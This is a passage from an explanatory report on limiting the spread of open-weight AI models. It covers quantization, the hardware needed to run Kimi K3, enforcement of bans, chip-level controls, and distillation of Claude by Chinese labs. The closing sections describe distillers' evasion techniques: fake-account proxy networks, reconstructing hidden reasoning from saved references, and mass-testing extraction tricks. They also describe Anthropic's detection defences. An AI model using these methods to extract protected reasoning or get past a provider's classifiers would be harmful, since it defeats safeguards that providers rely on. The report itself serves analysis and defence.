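In qtum's test, the lossless version typically gave the right token a probability of 74 per cent, and the three smallest copies gave it 51 to 53 per cent. That drop is well outside the margins of error, but the differences among the three small copies are within them. qtum's own two copies scored 1.919 ± 0.047 and 1.963 ± 0.049, so the test could not detect any harm from removing the 64 experts. This is weak evidence that the removal was harmless, because the test used only about 6,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, and qtum had taken the English part of the calibration sample from the same collection.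 The test would be unlikely to show whether K3 had become worse at Swahili, for example.

The same 594 GB file scored 1.882 in qtum's test and 2.579 in Unsloth's, so scores in the two columns are not comparable. Unsloth also found that its 861 GB copy chose the same next token as the original 90 per cent of the time, and its 594 GB copy 79 per cent of the time. GrEarl had run no perplexity test or benchmark on the 929 GB copy, and qtum only spot-checked some code and reasoning in Chinese. None of these figures measures how the copies would do on a long task.

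There is also a limit to how small a usable copy can be. When qtum tried a format with 1.1 bits per weight, which keeps little more than the sign of each weight, the file came to 467 GiB and its perplexity was about 500,000. That is worse than random guessing among K3's 163,840 possible tokens, which would score 163,840. A larger file isn't always a better copy, either. Unsloth measured a perplexity of 55 for another uploader's 619 GB copy, which was larger than its own. Unsloth has an interest in making rivals look bad, but a downloader who chooses by size alone could well end up with a useless copy.

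### Compared with MP3s and compressed films

Pirated music and films also depended on compression. An MP3 at 128 kilobits per second is about an eleventh the size of the same track on a CD, and going from 16 bits per weight to 1.7 is a similar reduction. An MP3 encoder saves bits where listeners are least likely to notice, such as on quiet sounds that a louder one drowns out. Calibration does something similar for weights.

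A quantized model's early mistakes can make its later work worse, whereas a blurred scene in a film doesn't affect the next scene. Viewers can follow the plot through a lot of blur, and plenty of people watched films recorded in a cinema with a camcorder. A viewer can also judge the picture within a minute, while someone with a 1-bit model may get good answers to short questions for weeks and discover the problem only when a long task goes wrong.

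Compressing an already compressed file adds new errors to those already there. This happens when someone turns an MP3 into a smaller MP3 or makes a 1-bit copy of K3, whose weights Moonshot had already rounded to 4 bits.

### Who gains from smaller files

Quantization helps distributors most when developers release a model at 16 bits and the rounded copy is small enough to run at home. Kim's 2.5-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B downloads in 11 minutes instead of 74 at 100 megabits per second, and it fits on an ordinary graphics card. Unsloth counted 5.1 million downloads of its Qwen3.8 files in five days. Each quantized version is also a different file, so a host that checks for the original's fingerprint will not detect the copy.

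This mainly hurts an enforcer who wants to stop ordinary use. A government laboratory or a well-funded criminal group gains less, because it can run the original and wouldn't want a copy that fails at long tasks. An enforcer who worries about long tasks, such as a multi-stage cyberattack, might even be glad if casual users have only 1-bit copies. But Kim's results and the November scores for DeepSeek suggest that this weakness in the copies may not last.

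Quantization saves less space when the developer has already rounded the weights. Unsloth cut the 2.4-trillion-weight version of Qwen3.8 from 4.9 TB to 508 GB, a saving of about 90 per cent, by going down to 1.7 bits per weight. Reducing K3 to the same 1.7 bits saved only 62 per cent, because Moonshot had already gone from 16 bits to 4, the step that loses the least quality. Similarly, Unsloth reports that its lossless copy of DeepSeek's V4-Flash is only 7 GB larger than its 4-bit copy. Distributors can't shrink such models as much, but they start with a smaller file, and the developer may have trained the model to tolerate the rounding.

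K3 may still be compressible below 4 bits. If Kim's method worked as well on K3 as on Qwen3.8-27B, a 2.5-bit copy would take up about 875 GB with no measurable loss. Nobody has yet shown this, and a model that starts at 4 bits may have less precision to spare. But anyone who keeps the original files can quantize them again whenever a better method appears.

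## Hardware: what it takes to run a model

Almost any phone, laptop or television can play a pirated film. The player reads the file once, so a two-hour film of 4 GB needs only about half a megabyte a second, which a cheap memory stick can supply. Running a language model is far more demanding because the computer has to read weights again for every token it writes. If every weight in Kimi K3 took up 4 bits, the computer would read 52 GB, as much data as 13 such films, to produce one fragment of a word. So a person can have a perfect copy of a large model but no practical way to run it.

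### Memory and speed

The computer has to keep the weights somewhere it can read them quickly, along with some working space:

memory needed ≈ size of the weight files + working space

Most of the working space is a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which saves the computer from recalculating them for each new token. In most models the cache grows with the length of the text, and each additional user needs a separate one. In most of K3's layers, however, the main cache stays the same size as the text grows, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models.

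Speed depends mainly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights per token

For each token, the processor needs every active weight at least once, meaning every weight the model uses for that token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory delivers in a second, therefore limits how fast the model runs. K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, and at 4 bits those take up 52 GB. Ordinary desktop memory delivers about 100 GB a second, which allows about two tokens a second. A fast solid-state disk delivers about 7 GB a second, which allows about one token every seven seconds.

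K3 takes longer to answer than these speeds suggest, because it always reasons in writing first. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that the output of reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens. The table shows how long an output of that length would take. The first three rows use the highest speeds the rule allows, and the last uses a speed that vLLM measured.

| Where the weights are | Bandwidth | Tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
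|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solid-state disk | 7 GB/s | 0.13 | 41 hours |
| Ordinary desktop memory | 100 GB/s | 1.9 | 2.9 hours |
| Main memory of a large server | 600 GB/s | 11.5 | 29 minutes |
| 16 data-centre GPUs | 128,000 GB/s | 118 (measured) | 2.8 minutes |

The original K3 files are slower still on a home machine. Moonshot rounded only the experts to 4 bits and left the attention layers, the output layer and some other parts at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Every token passes through those higher-precision parts, which hold roughly 55 billion of the 104 billion active weights and take up about 110 GB at 16 bits. The experts that the router picks add another 26 GB, so the computer reads about 136 GB per token, and desktop memory could not produce even one token a second. The same assumptions give a total file size of 1.56 TB, which matches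 the real download. The 52 GB figure fits copies in which an uploader has rounded the other layers too, such as GrEarl's, which needs about 47 GB per token.

The mixture-of-experts design makes K3 much faster than its size suggests. A model that used all 2.8 trillion weights for every token would read 1.4 TB each time at 4 bits per weight, which would take 14 seconds from desktop memory. But the design does not reduce the memory K3 needs, because the router's choice of experts changes from token to token and the owner cannot know in advance which ones to keep in memory. Some programs for home use keep the shared layers in fast memory and fetch only the experts from disk. With K3's original files, that leaves 26 GB to fetch per token, which takes nearly four seconds from a 7 GB/s disk.

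### The machines that run Kimi K3

Large models usually run on accelerators, chips that do the arithmetic of AI and have their own very fast memory. The smallest set-ups that vLLM recommends for K3 are eight NVIDIA B300 data-centre GPUs or eight AMD MI355Xs. Each of these chips has 288 GB of memory, so eight hold 2.3 TB. NVIDIA's previous chip, the B200, has 192 GB. Eight B200s hold 1,536 GB, slightly less than K3's 1,560 GB file, and vLLM sets a minimum of 16. Lambda, an American cloud company, also ran a single copy of the model across 16 GPUs.

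On 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, one user got 118 tokens a second, an eighth of the roughly 940 the speed rule would allow. Much of the gap probably comes from the chips exchanging results at every layer. vLLM tripled the speed to 370 tokens a second with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass. K3 advanced by about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding tasks, compared with 2.6 in creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess.

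Running K3 takes little special skill. vLLM, software for running models, supported K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, and the basic set-up is a single command. Hyperstack (2026), a British cloud company, had K3 answering questions on rented GPUs the next day, 11 minutes after starting the software. Hyperstack was advertising its own service, but NVIDIA also had a similar set-up working, and its page for K3 lists eight GB300s as the test hardware (NVIDIA 2026).

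Moonshot recommends much larger "supernode" systems of 64 or more accelerators joined by very fast links, according to SemiAnalysis, which credits the company's blog and model card. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) also attributes the advice to the model card, but dismisses it as a footnote rather than a plan for sizing a cluster. Hyperstack explains that K3 runs more efficiently when more chips can exchange data quickly. That matters to a company with thousands of customers. An enforcer who looked only for systems of 64 or more chips would miss anyone running K3 on eight.

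Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, estimated that a server able to run Kimi K3 at a practical speed would need 12 to 16 of NVIDIA's older H200 chips and cost 100 to 200 million yen (about $670,000 to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar). Raymond thought this was unrealistic for an individual but possible for a company or research institute.

Renting is much cheaper for anyone who needs the model only briefly. Assuming a B300 rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $40 an hour, or about $6,700 for a week. A criminal group planning one serious attack could afford that, and so could many hobbyists if they split the bill.

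A patient individual may also be able to run one of the heavily compressed copies at home. In 2025, Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 800 GB a second for roughly $10,000. qtum pruned K3 to fit machines of this size. By the speed rule, such a copy could generate at most about 20 tokens a second, and it would leave almost no memory free for working space. That speed is usable, but the model would have lost a good deal of accuracy.

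### What runs on one gaming card

Much smaller models run comfortably on gaming hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on one gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost less than $2,500.

Epoch first used the memory rule to work out the largest model that would fit. It allowed 0.54 bytes per weight, typical of 4-bit copies, plus 6.6 GiB for the cache of an 8,000-token text and 2 GiB for the software. On the RTX 4090, the previous top card, a model with 27 billion weights needs 22.2 GiB of the 22.4 available. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, enough for about 40 billion weights. Speed is no obstacle, because the card can read all of that model's roughly 22 GB from memory about 80 times a second.

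Epoch then collected scores for the leading open models under these limits, fitted a straight line to the best scores over time, and did the same for frontier models. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Hard science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions across many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
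| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, in Epoch's data, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74 per cent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024, when people could use it only through OpenAI's services.

The four measures overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the two question sets. Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result is consistent with this, since users' votes are harder to prepare for and gave the longest lag. But home models were also catching up faster on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

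The size limit depends on how people use the model. At 20,000 tokens, the cache would take up 15 GiB, and the largest model an RTX 5090 could hold would shrink from 40 billion weights to about 25 billion. But Epoch left out models that are split between the card and slower memory, so people willing to wait longer for output can run better models than the study assumed.

None of the four measures involves long tasks in which a model uses tools, and home models look weaker on those. Moonshot's model card lists K3 at 67.5 per cent on DeepSWE's software engineering tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73 per cent. Kim's 2.5-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B solved 41 per cent, which is a lot for a model that fits on an ordinary gaming card. The comparison is rough because the tests used different agent software.

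Most households do not own a card like the RTX 5090, and memory prices rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought up the supply. But smaller cards are common among gamers, and any recent laptop can run a small model. Unlike a rack of B300s, these are general consumer goods, and a government could hardly license them all. An enforcer who wants to suppress a small model therefore has to do it before people download the file.

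### One user and a million users

A data centre uses weights more efficiently than a home computer does. It runs many conversations at once, so a chip can read a block of weights from memory once and apply it to hundreds of users' tokens before moving on. A person running K3 alone has to read the weights for just their own tokens. A company also needs thousands of simultaneous users to keep K3's 896 experts in use.

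A company that has a model's weights still needs many chips to serve it to a large number of users. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American.

Serving a million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day would take an average of about 230,000 tokens a second. If each chip, shared among many users, produced 1,000 tokens a second, the operator would need roughly 230 chips running constantly, though actual speeds vary a lot with the set-up. That is 29 eight-chip servers drawing about 400 kilowatts, and busy times would require more chips and power.

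An operator at this scale needs a building with industrial power and cooling, a supplier for the chips and a way to collect money, and an enforcer can act against any of these. Inspectors can visit the site, and a government can require a licence to operate it. Film pirates needed far less, because each viewer's own device played the film.

But 400 kilowatts is not much for a commercial data centre, which may draw tens of megawatts. The servers could sit in a rented hall among hundreds of other customers' machines. Their traffic would not reveal them either, because an answer of 20,000 tokens is about 80 kilobytes of text, one fifty-thousandth the size of a film. Because the answers are so small, a user on the other side of the world would hardly notice the distance.

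If a million people run a small, 27-billion-weight model at home, they use a million separate graphics cards and don't depend on an operator. Authorities therefore have no data center to find.

### Whether a ban can reach the machines

According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese laboratory's release of weights. Once Moonshot had published K3, a US ban could therefore target only its hosts, the machines that run it and its users.

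MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to outlaw any that fail a safety assessment. He argues that bad actors would not easily get a banned model, because they would have to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a US ban can reach all of these. He also argues that the ban would drive the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies as stolen credit cards. He compares this to gun control, which governments enforce even though some criminals still get guns.

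MacCarthy also quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposite view. Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the files. The Week's *AI* reports that a coalition of 200 smaller technology companies also argued that restricting access would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. Many start-ups build on these models, so they had an interest in the outcome.

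Peng is right about small models, which anyone can download over a home line in minutes and use immediately. His argument is much weaker for K3, which takes more than a day to download on the same line and needs at least eight data-centre chips to run well. Only a server with a very fast connection can download it in minutes. A bad actor abroad could download K3, but would have to buy or rent machines to run it, and a ban can make that harder.

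MacCarthy's argument holds for ordinary use of very large models but is weaker for small ones. Most people who use K3 will use it through a company that runs it for them, and that company's legal department would not knowingly break a ban. But people who run Qwen3.8-27B on a gaming card don't need a cloud company, and once they have downloaded the model they don't need a platform either.

Even for K3, cloud companies are an imperfect control point. They know who pays for each machine and can cut a customer off, as the platforms in earlier piracy cases could. But they do not normally look at what a customer's software is doing, and an order for K3 would not stand out because eight accelerators is the standard size of a server. A determined customer can also disguise the files. The market is also wider than the three companies MacCarthy names, and includes Hyperstack, a British company that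 had K3 running within a day.

MacCarthy accepts that the hard part is dealing with offshore facilities, AI companies and customers, which US law does not easily reach. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow technical risks and requiring compliance with US safety rules for any model sold in the American market.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites figures that show how far such an agreement could go. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions (clusters of data centres from which cloud companies sell computing), and 30 of those offer GPUs. The United States and China together have 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world has 52. By another measure, the United States holds about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. If both governments agreed to ban a model, they could directly reach about 90 per cent of the large-scale computing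 power. American companies also own many of the regions elsewhere, so a US order would have some effect there.

However, K3 needs only a tiny part of what remains. Gomes cites a network, broken up by the US Department of Justice, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips. If they were all H200s, they could run over 300 copies of K3 at 16 chips each. To deny the model to every determined user, an enforcer would have to stop every such shipment.

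A company trying to serve the whole world needs many more chips and is easier to limit. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, one speaker argues for cutting China off from American computing power, partly to make it harder for Chinese companies to serve their models globally. Moonshot's decision to turn away subscribers suggests that such limits can have an effect. Froman, another speaker, describes a letter from 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, warning that early limits on open-weight models would push innovation offshore. Several of these companies sell chips or cloud computing and would lose business if that happened.

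A government can block foreign companies that advertise banned models more easily than it can stop people from running those models on rented servers abroad. It can order internet providers to block a company's service and card companies to refuse its payments. That would put off most casual users, but someone with a virtual private network and a cryptocurrency wallet could get round both measures. The measures would also miss a user who rents GPUs from a foreign company and loads the weights onto them, because that company doesn't advertise a banned model.

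People who worry about where their data goes, rather than what a model can do, care mainly about where the server is. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that the safety question is "who owns and operates" the server. An American company running K3 on its own machines sends nothing to China, but it would still be breaking the law if the government had banned K3 because of what it can do.

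### Putting the control in the chip

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, opposes restricting the weights. He argues that if governments restrict open models and offer no supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, and nobody will be able to monitor them. People can also run compressed models on their own computers with free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio.

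Some of his evidence for this displacement is weaker than the smuggling case. He cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The figure includes suspicions as well as proof, and it shows only that people ignore workplace bans on public chatbots, which carry much smaller penalties than a criminal law would.

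Gomes would build the control into the hardware instead. He draws on FlexHEG (Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees), a proposal to fit AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a separate processor that checks how people use them. He suggests starting with three rules. Large training runs would produce a signed record. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would stop people from making unauthorised copies. Chips would have to check in periodically with a licensing authority or lose some of their capabilities. Offline machines could use licences that their owners renew from time to time.

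The concentration of chip-making helps this plan, since NVIDIA designs most of the leading chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. But Gomes accepts that existing chips would keep working for years without such controls. That is a large gap for K3, which already runs on H200s and B300s. His second rule would also do little about copies already in circulation, because people could run them on the old chips.

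NVIDIA tried something similar in February 2021, when it announced that its new RTX 3060 gaming card would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and run it at about half speed. Miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers could not find them, and NVIDIA wanted miners to buy a separate line of cards instead. The card's driver, the software that controls it, looked for the pattern of work that Ethereum mining produces. The driver, the chip and the card's built-in software also checked one another, so that users could not simply install a modified driver.

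The limit did not last. In March 2021 NVIDIA accidentally released a test version of the driver without it. In May the company extended the limit to new versions of its other popular gaming cards. By August, the mining program NBMiner could get about 70 per cent of full speed out of the restricted cards, and in May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored full speed. Four months later Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, so the limit no longer had a purpose.

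NVIDIA slowed miners down for about 15 months, and only partly for the second half of that time. A sealed enclosure might not fail as quickly, because it would be harder to break than a driver. Miners also had a strong incentive, since extra speed earned them money. A state or a criminal group that badly wanted a banned model would have a different incentive, and a state would have better laboratories.

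A limit on models would also be harder to design than one on Ethereum mining. Mining had a recognisable pattern, but K3 does mostly the same kind of arithmetic as any other large model, so a chip that monitored only the calculations would struggle to distinguish a banned model from a permitted one. A chip could more easily count the other chips it is connected to. If unlicensed chips could work only in small groups, K3 would not run well on them, but a model that fits on one gaming card would be unaffected.

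## Distillation: copying the ability without the file

Someone who cannot run Kimi K3 may still be able to run a small model that learned from it. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's ability, but its weights are different, and the developer never has to copy the teacher's file. The developer can train the student either on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible output or on the text it generates.

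### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the first method its name and best-known form. The three researchers, then at Google, wanted to transfer what a large, slow model had learned to one cheap enough to serve many users. An ordinary training example gives only the right answer, such as "car" for a photo of a BMW. The large model, called the teacher, also gives a small probability to each wrong answer, and those probabilities show which categories it treats as similar. It is very unlikely to mistake the BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot.

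A model first gives each possible answer *i* a score, *z*, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

*q*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all answers *j*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose the teacher scores "car" at 10, "garbage truck" at 4 and "carrot" at −2.

| Temperature | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
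| 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

At a temperature of 1 the wrong answers are so close to zero that they hardly affect the student's training. At 4 the student can learn from them. Hinton and colleagues trained the student to reduce two errors at once:

loss = *T*² × C(teacher's probabilities at *T*, student's at *T*) + *w* × C(correct answer, student's probabilities at 1)

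C is the cross-entropy, −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, which is smallest when the student's probabilities *q* match the target *p*. The weight *w* is usually small, so the student learns mostly from the teacher. A higher temperature weakens the first term's influence on training by a factor of about *T*², and multiplying that term by *T*² restores it.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" (2015) reports a test of the method on handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another experiment, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test, after a correction for its bias against giving that answer. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large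 network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

A language model's possible answers are tokens, so K3 produces 163,840 probabilities for each token it writes. Anyone with the weights can record all of these probabilities. Providers of closed models usually return only the text, or the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so in practice this method requires the teacher's weights.

### Training on written answers

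A distiller with only a paid account can send the teacher questions, save the answers and fine-tune a student on them. The student goes through each answer token by token, and training makes the token that the teacher wrote more probable:

loss = average of −ln *q*(the token the teacher wrote)

The student is trained to minimize the average in the perplexity formula, measured on the teacher's text, so it learns to predict that text. The text includes only the word the teacher produced at each step, so each token is less informative than it would be with the full set of probabilities. The most useful text is the reasoning that recent models write before they answer, because it shows how to break down a problem and catch mistakes.

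In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, along with several much smaller student models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. The same month, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried the same thing with 1,000 examples in *s1* (2025). They chose questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, paired each with reasoning written by Google's Gemini, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about $20 of rented time at $3 per chip-hour. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, used reasoning from R1 instead of Gemini.

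The scores below, on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, come from Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Teacher | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | September 2024 | 47% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1 | January 2025 | 48% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | R1 | January 2025 | 62% |
| s1-32B | Gemini | January 2025 | 59.6% |
| s1.1-32B | R1 | February 2025 | 63.6% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Updated R1 | May 2025 | 61% |

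GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so the gap between s1-32B and s1.1-32B is eight questions, and the three 32-billion-weight students did about equally well. On this test, a student learned about as much from 1,000 chosen examples as from 800,000. The larger set covered more kinds of task, but one science test would not measure that breadth. The gap between DeepSeek's two students is also less certain than it looks, because DeepSeek itself reported 59 per cent for the smaller one.

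Only a capable base model can learn so much from so little data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a longer work that includes the s1 experiment, concludes that the pretrained weights already contained a latent ability to reason. Alibaba had paid for most of the training before Muennighoff and colleagues started. Some of s1-32B's performance came from a trick that needed no teacher model. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers' software added the word "Wait", which often made it recheck its work. This raised its score on the AIME maths competition from 50 to 57 per cent.

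### What the student does not inherit

Early attempts to copy chatbots by training on their answers were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the models had mostly copied its style and were little better at tasks the training examples did not cover. The researchers advised developers to work on better base models.

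The R1 and s1 students show that written reasoning can pass on more than style, but a student still falls short of its teacher. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, so the 32-billion-weight student closed about three-fifths of the gap between Qwen2.5 and R1. The 8-billion-weight student of May 2025 came almost as close to R1's original score as the larger student did, with a quarter of the weights, but it had a newer teacher and a newer base. The better base probably explains much of the gain, since Epoch's data list Alibaba's own Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights at 60 per cent.

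According to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, the US State Department said in a diplomatic cable of April 2026 that models made by unauthorised distillation seem comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. That fits what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023, although the quoted passage contains no measurements, and the department was trying to draw attention to what it described as widespread efforts by Chinese companies to steal American AI developers' intellectual property.

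Anthropic is more worried about what does get through. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a student of a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over to most tasks. The report gives no figures for this. The experiment with the missing 3s makes it plausible that a student learns more than its examples show directly, but that student had the teacher's full probabilities, whereas a distiller of Claude has only text.

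Anthropic also claims that its safeguards do not pass to the student model. This is easy to believe, because a distiller wants finished code and worked solutions and has little reason to collect refusals. Some of the safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, and training on the model's answers would not reproduce those. The student's developer can add its own safeguards.

### Compared with copying films and programs

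Nobody can remake a film by watching it. A camcorder in a cinema produces a worse copy of the same film, which the studio can still recognise and claim. Programs are easier to reproduce without copying. In the early 1980s, engineers at Compaq wrote a replacement for the BIOS, the built-in software that other companies needed to make a computer compatible with IBM's. They worked from a description of what the program did and copied none of its code. The work took skilled programmers months, even though the program was small and IBM had documented it in detail.

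Nobody can retype banned weights as programmers retyped DeCSS, but a developer can train another model to do some of the same things. In distillation, the training algorithm does most of the work of copying those abilities. Earlier digital contraband had no real equivalent to a student model that costs $20 to train once the base model exists. At the same cost per example, training a student of that size on 800,000 examples would take about 5,500 chip-hours, or roughly $17,000.

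The student model's files share no bytes with the teacher's, so a host that checks fingerprints will find no match, and there is no copied file to name in a copyright notice like the ones Meta sent over LLaMA. Providers rely mainly on their terms of service, which bind only people who sign up. Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese company, bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from services that pass users' requests to the model and keep the replies. Such a buyer may never have agreed to Anthropic's terms.

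The limits on outgoing traffic that make it hard to steal a model's weights don't help against distillation either, because the provider's servers are supposed to send out answers, and answers take up little space. Twenty-three million answers of 1,000 tokens each would come to about 92 GB of text, less than many modern games.

### The accusations against Moonshot

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of harvesting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access limits to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a site that covers law and national security.

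Moonshot AI unveiled K3 in mid-July. Within days a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published an analysis showing that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Then Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's top publicly available model, to build K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he also alleged that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was considering sanctions. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegation "entirely unfounded", and Moonshot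 did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Kratsios's post did not include the evidence. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV objected that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally by April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough to distil. If so, Fable 5 cannot have shaped K3's main training, but it could still have supplied examples for a late round of fine-tuning, since it came out in June and Moonshot did not publish K3's weights until 27 July.

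The evidence Anthropic published in September supports a different charge from the one Kratsios made. The company attributed the following exchanges, mostly with its Opus models, to Chinese developers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
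| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic alleged that Moonshot secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, the vast majority to Opus. The report describes only one attempt on Fable, by Zhipu, which gave up. So Anthropic has documented a large campaign by Moonshot against Claude, but the specific claim about Fable rests on information the US government had not published with its accusation.

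K3 calling itself Claude is weaker evidence of distillation than it seems. A model can pick up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the public web. The screenshot may also have shown Claude itself, if Moonshot was passing requests to it. After 27 July, anyone could rule out the second explanation by running the published weights.

The counts come from Anthropic, which competes with all five developers. Not every exchange is a training example. Some labs used Claude to grade answers, clean up data or write code for their own research, and a single long task can involve hundreds of exchanges. Even if Moonshot did everything alleged, it still had to build a base model of 2.8 trillion weights. Claude's answers could not have replaced that work, though they may have made K3 much better at reasoning and coding.

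### What a provider can see and block

Every request to a closed model passes through its owner's servers, which gives the owner an advantage film studios never had. One request from a distiller may look like any other customer's. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The company becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. It also compares payment methods, timing and IP addresses. In the February case, it matched some requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

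Distillers evade detection and bans by buying access from proxy services that run thousands of fake accounts and mix distillation with other customers' traffic. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Labs that distill also react quickly to new models. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

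Anthropic therefore also tries to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning and returns the full version only as a coded reference, which later requests can use to continue the same work. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, started new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. Another lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning, then ran a larger campaign with the few tricks that worked.

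On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new measures had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes the measures. New accounts using Claude's API can no longer edit certain parts of the conversation before Claude's reasoning, and older models with weaker protection can no longer read reasoning produced by newer ones. Two classifiers, programs trained to recognise extraction attempts, block suspicious requests. Anthropic also bans whole networks of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign.

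Anthropic gave up revenue from trillions of tokens and lost some goodwill by taking these measures. Since late September it has charged for some requests that it blocks, to make repeated probing expensive. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the company's false positive rate as under 0.1 per cent, which could still mean hundreds of wrongly blocked requests in every million.

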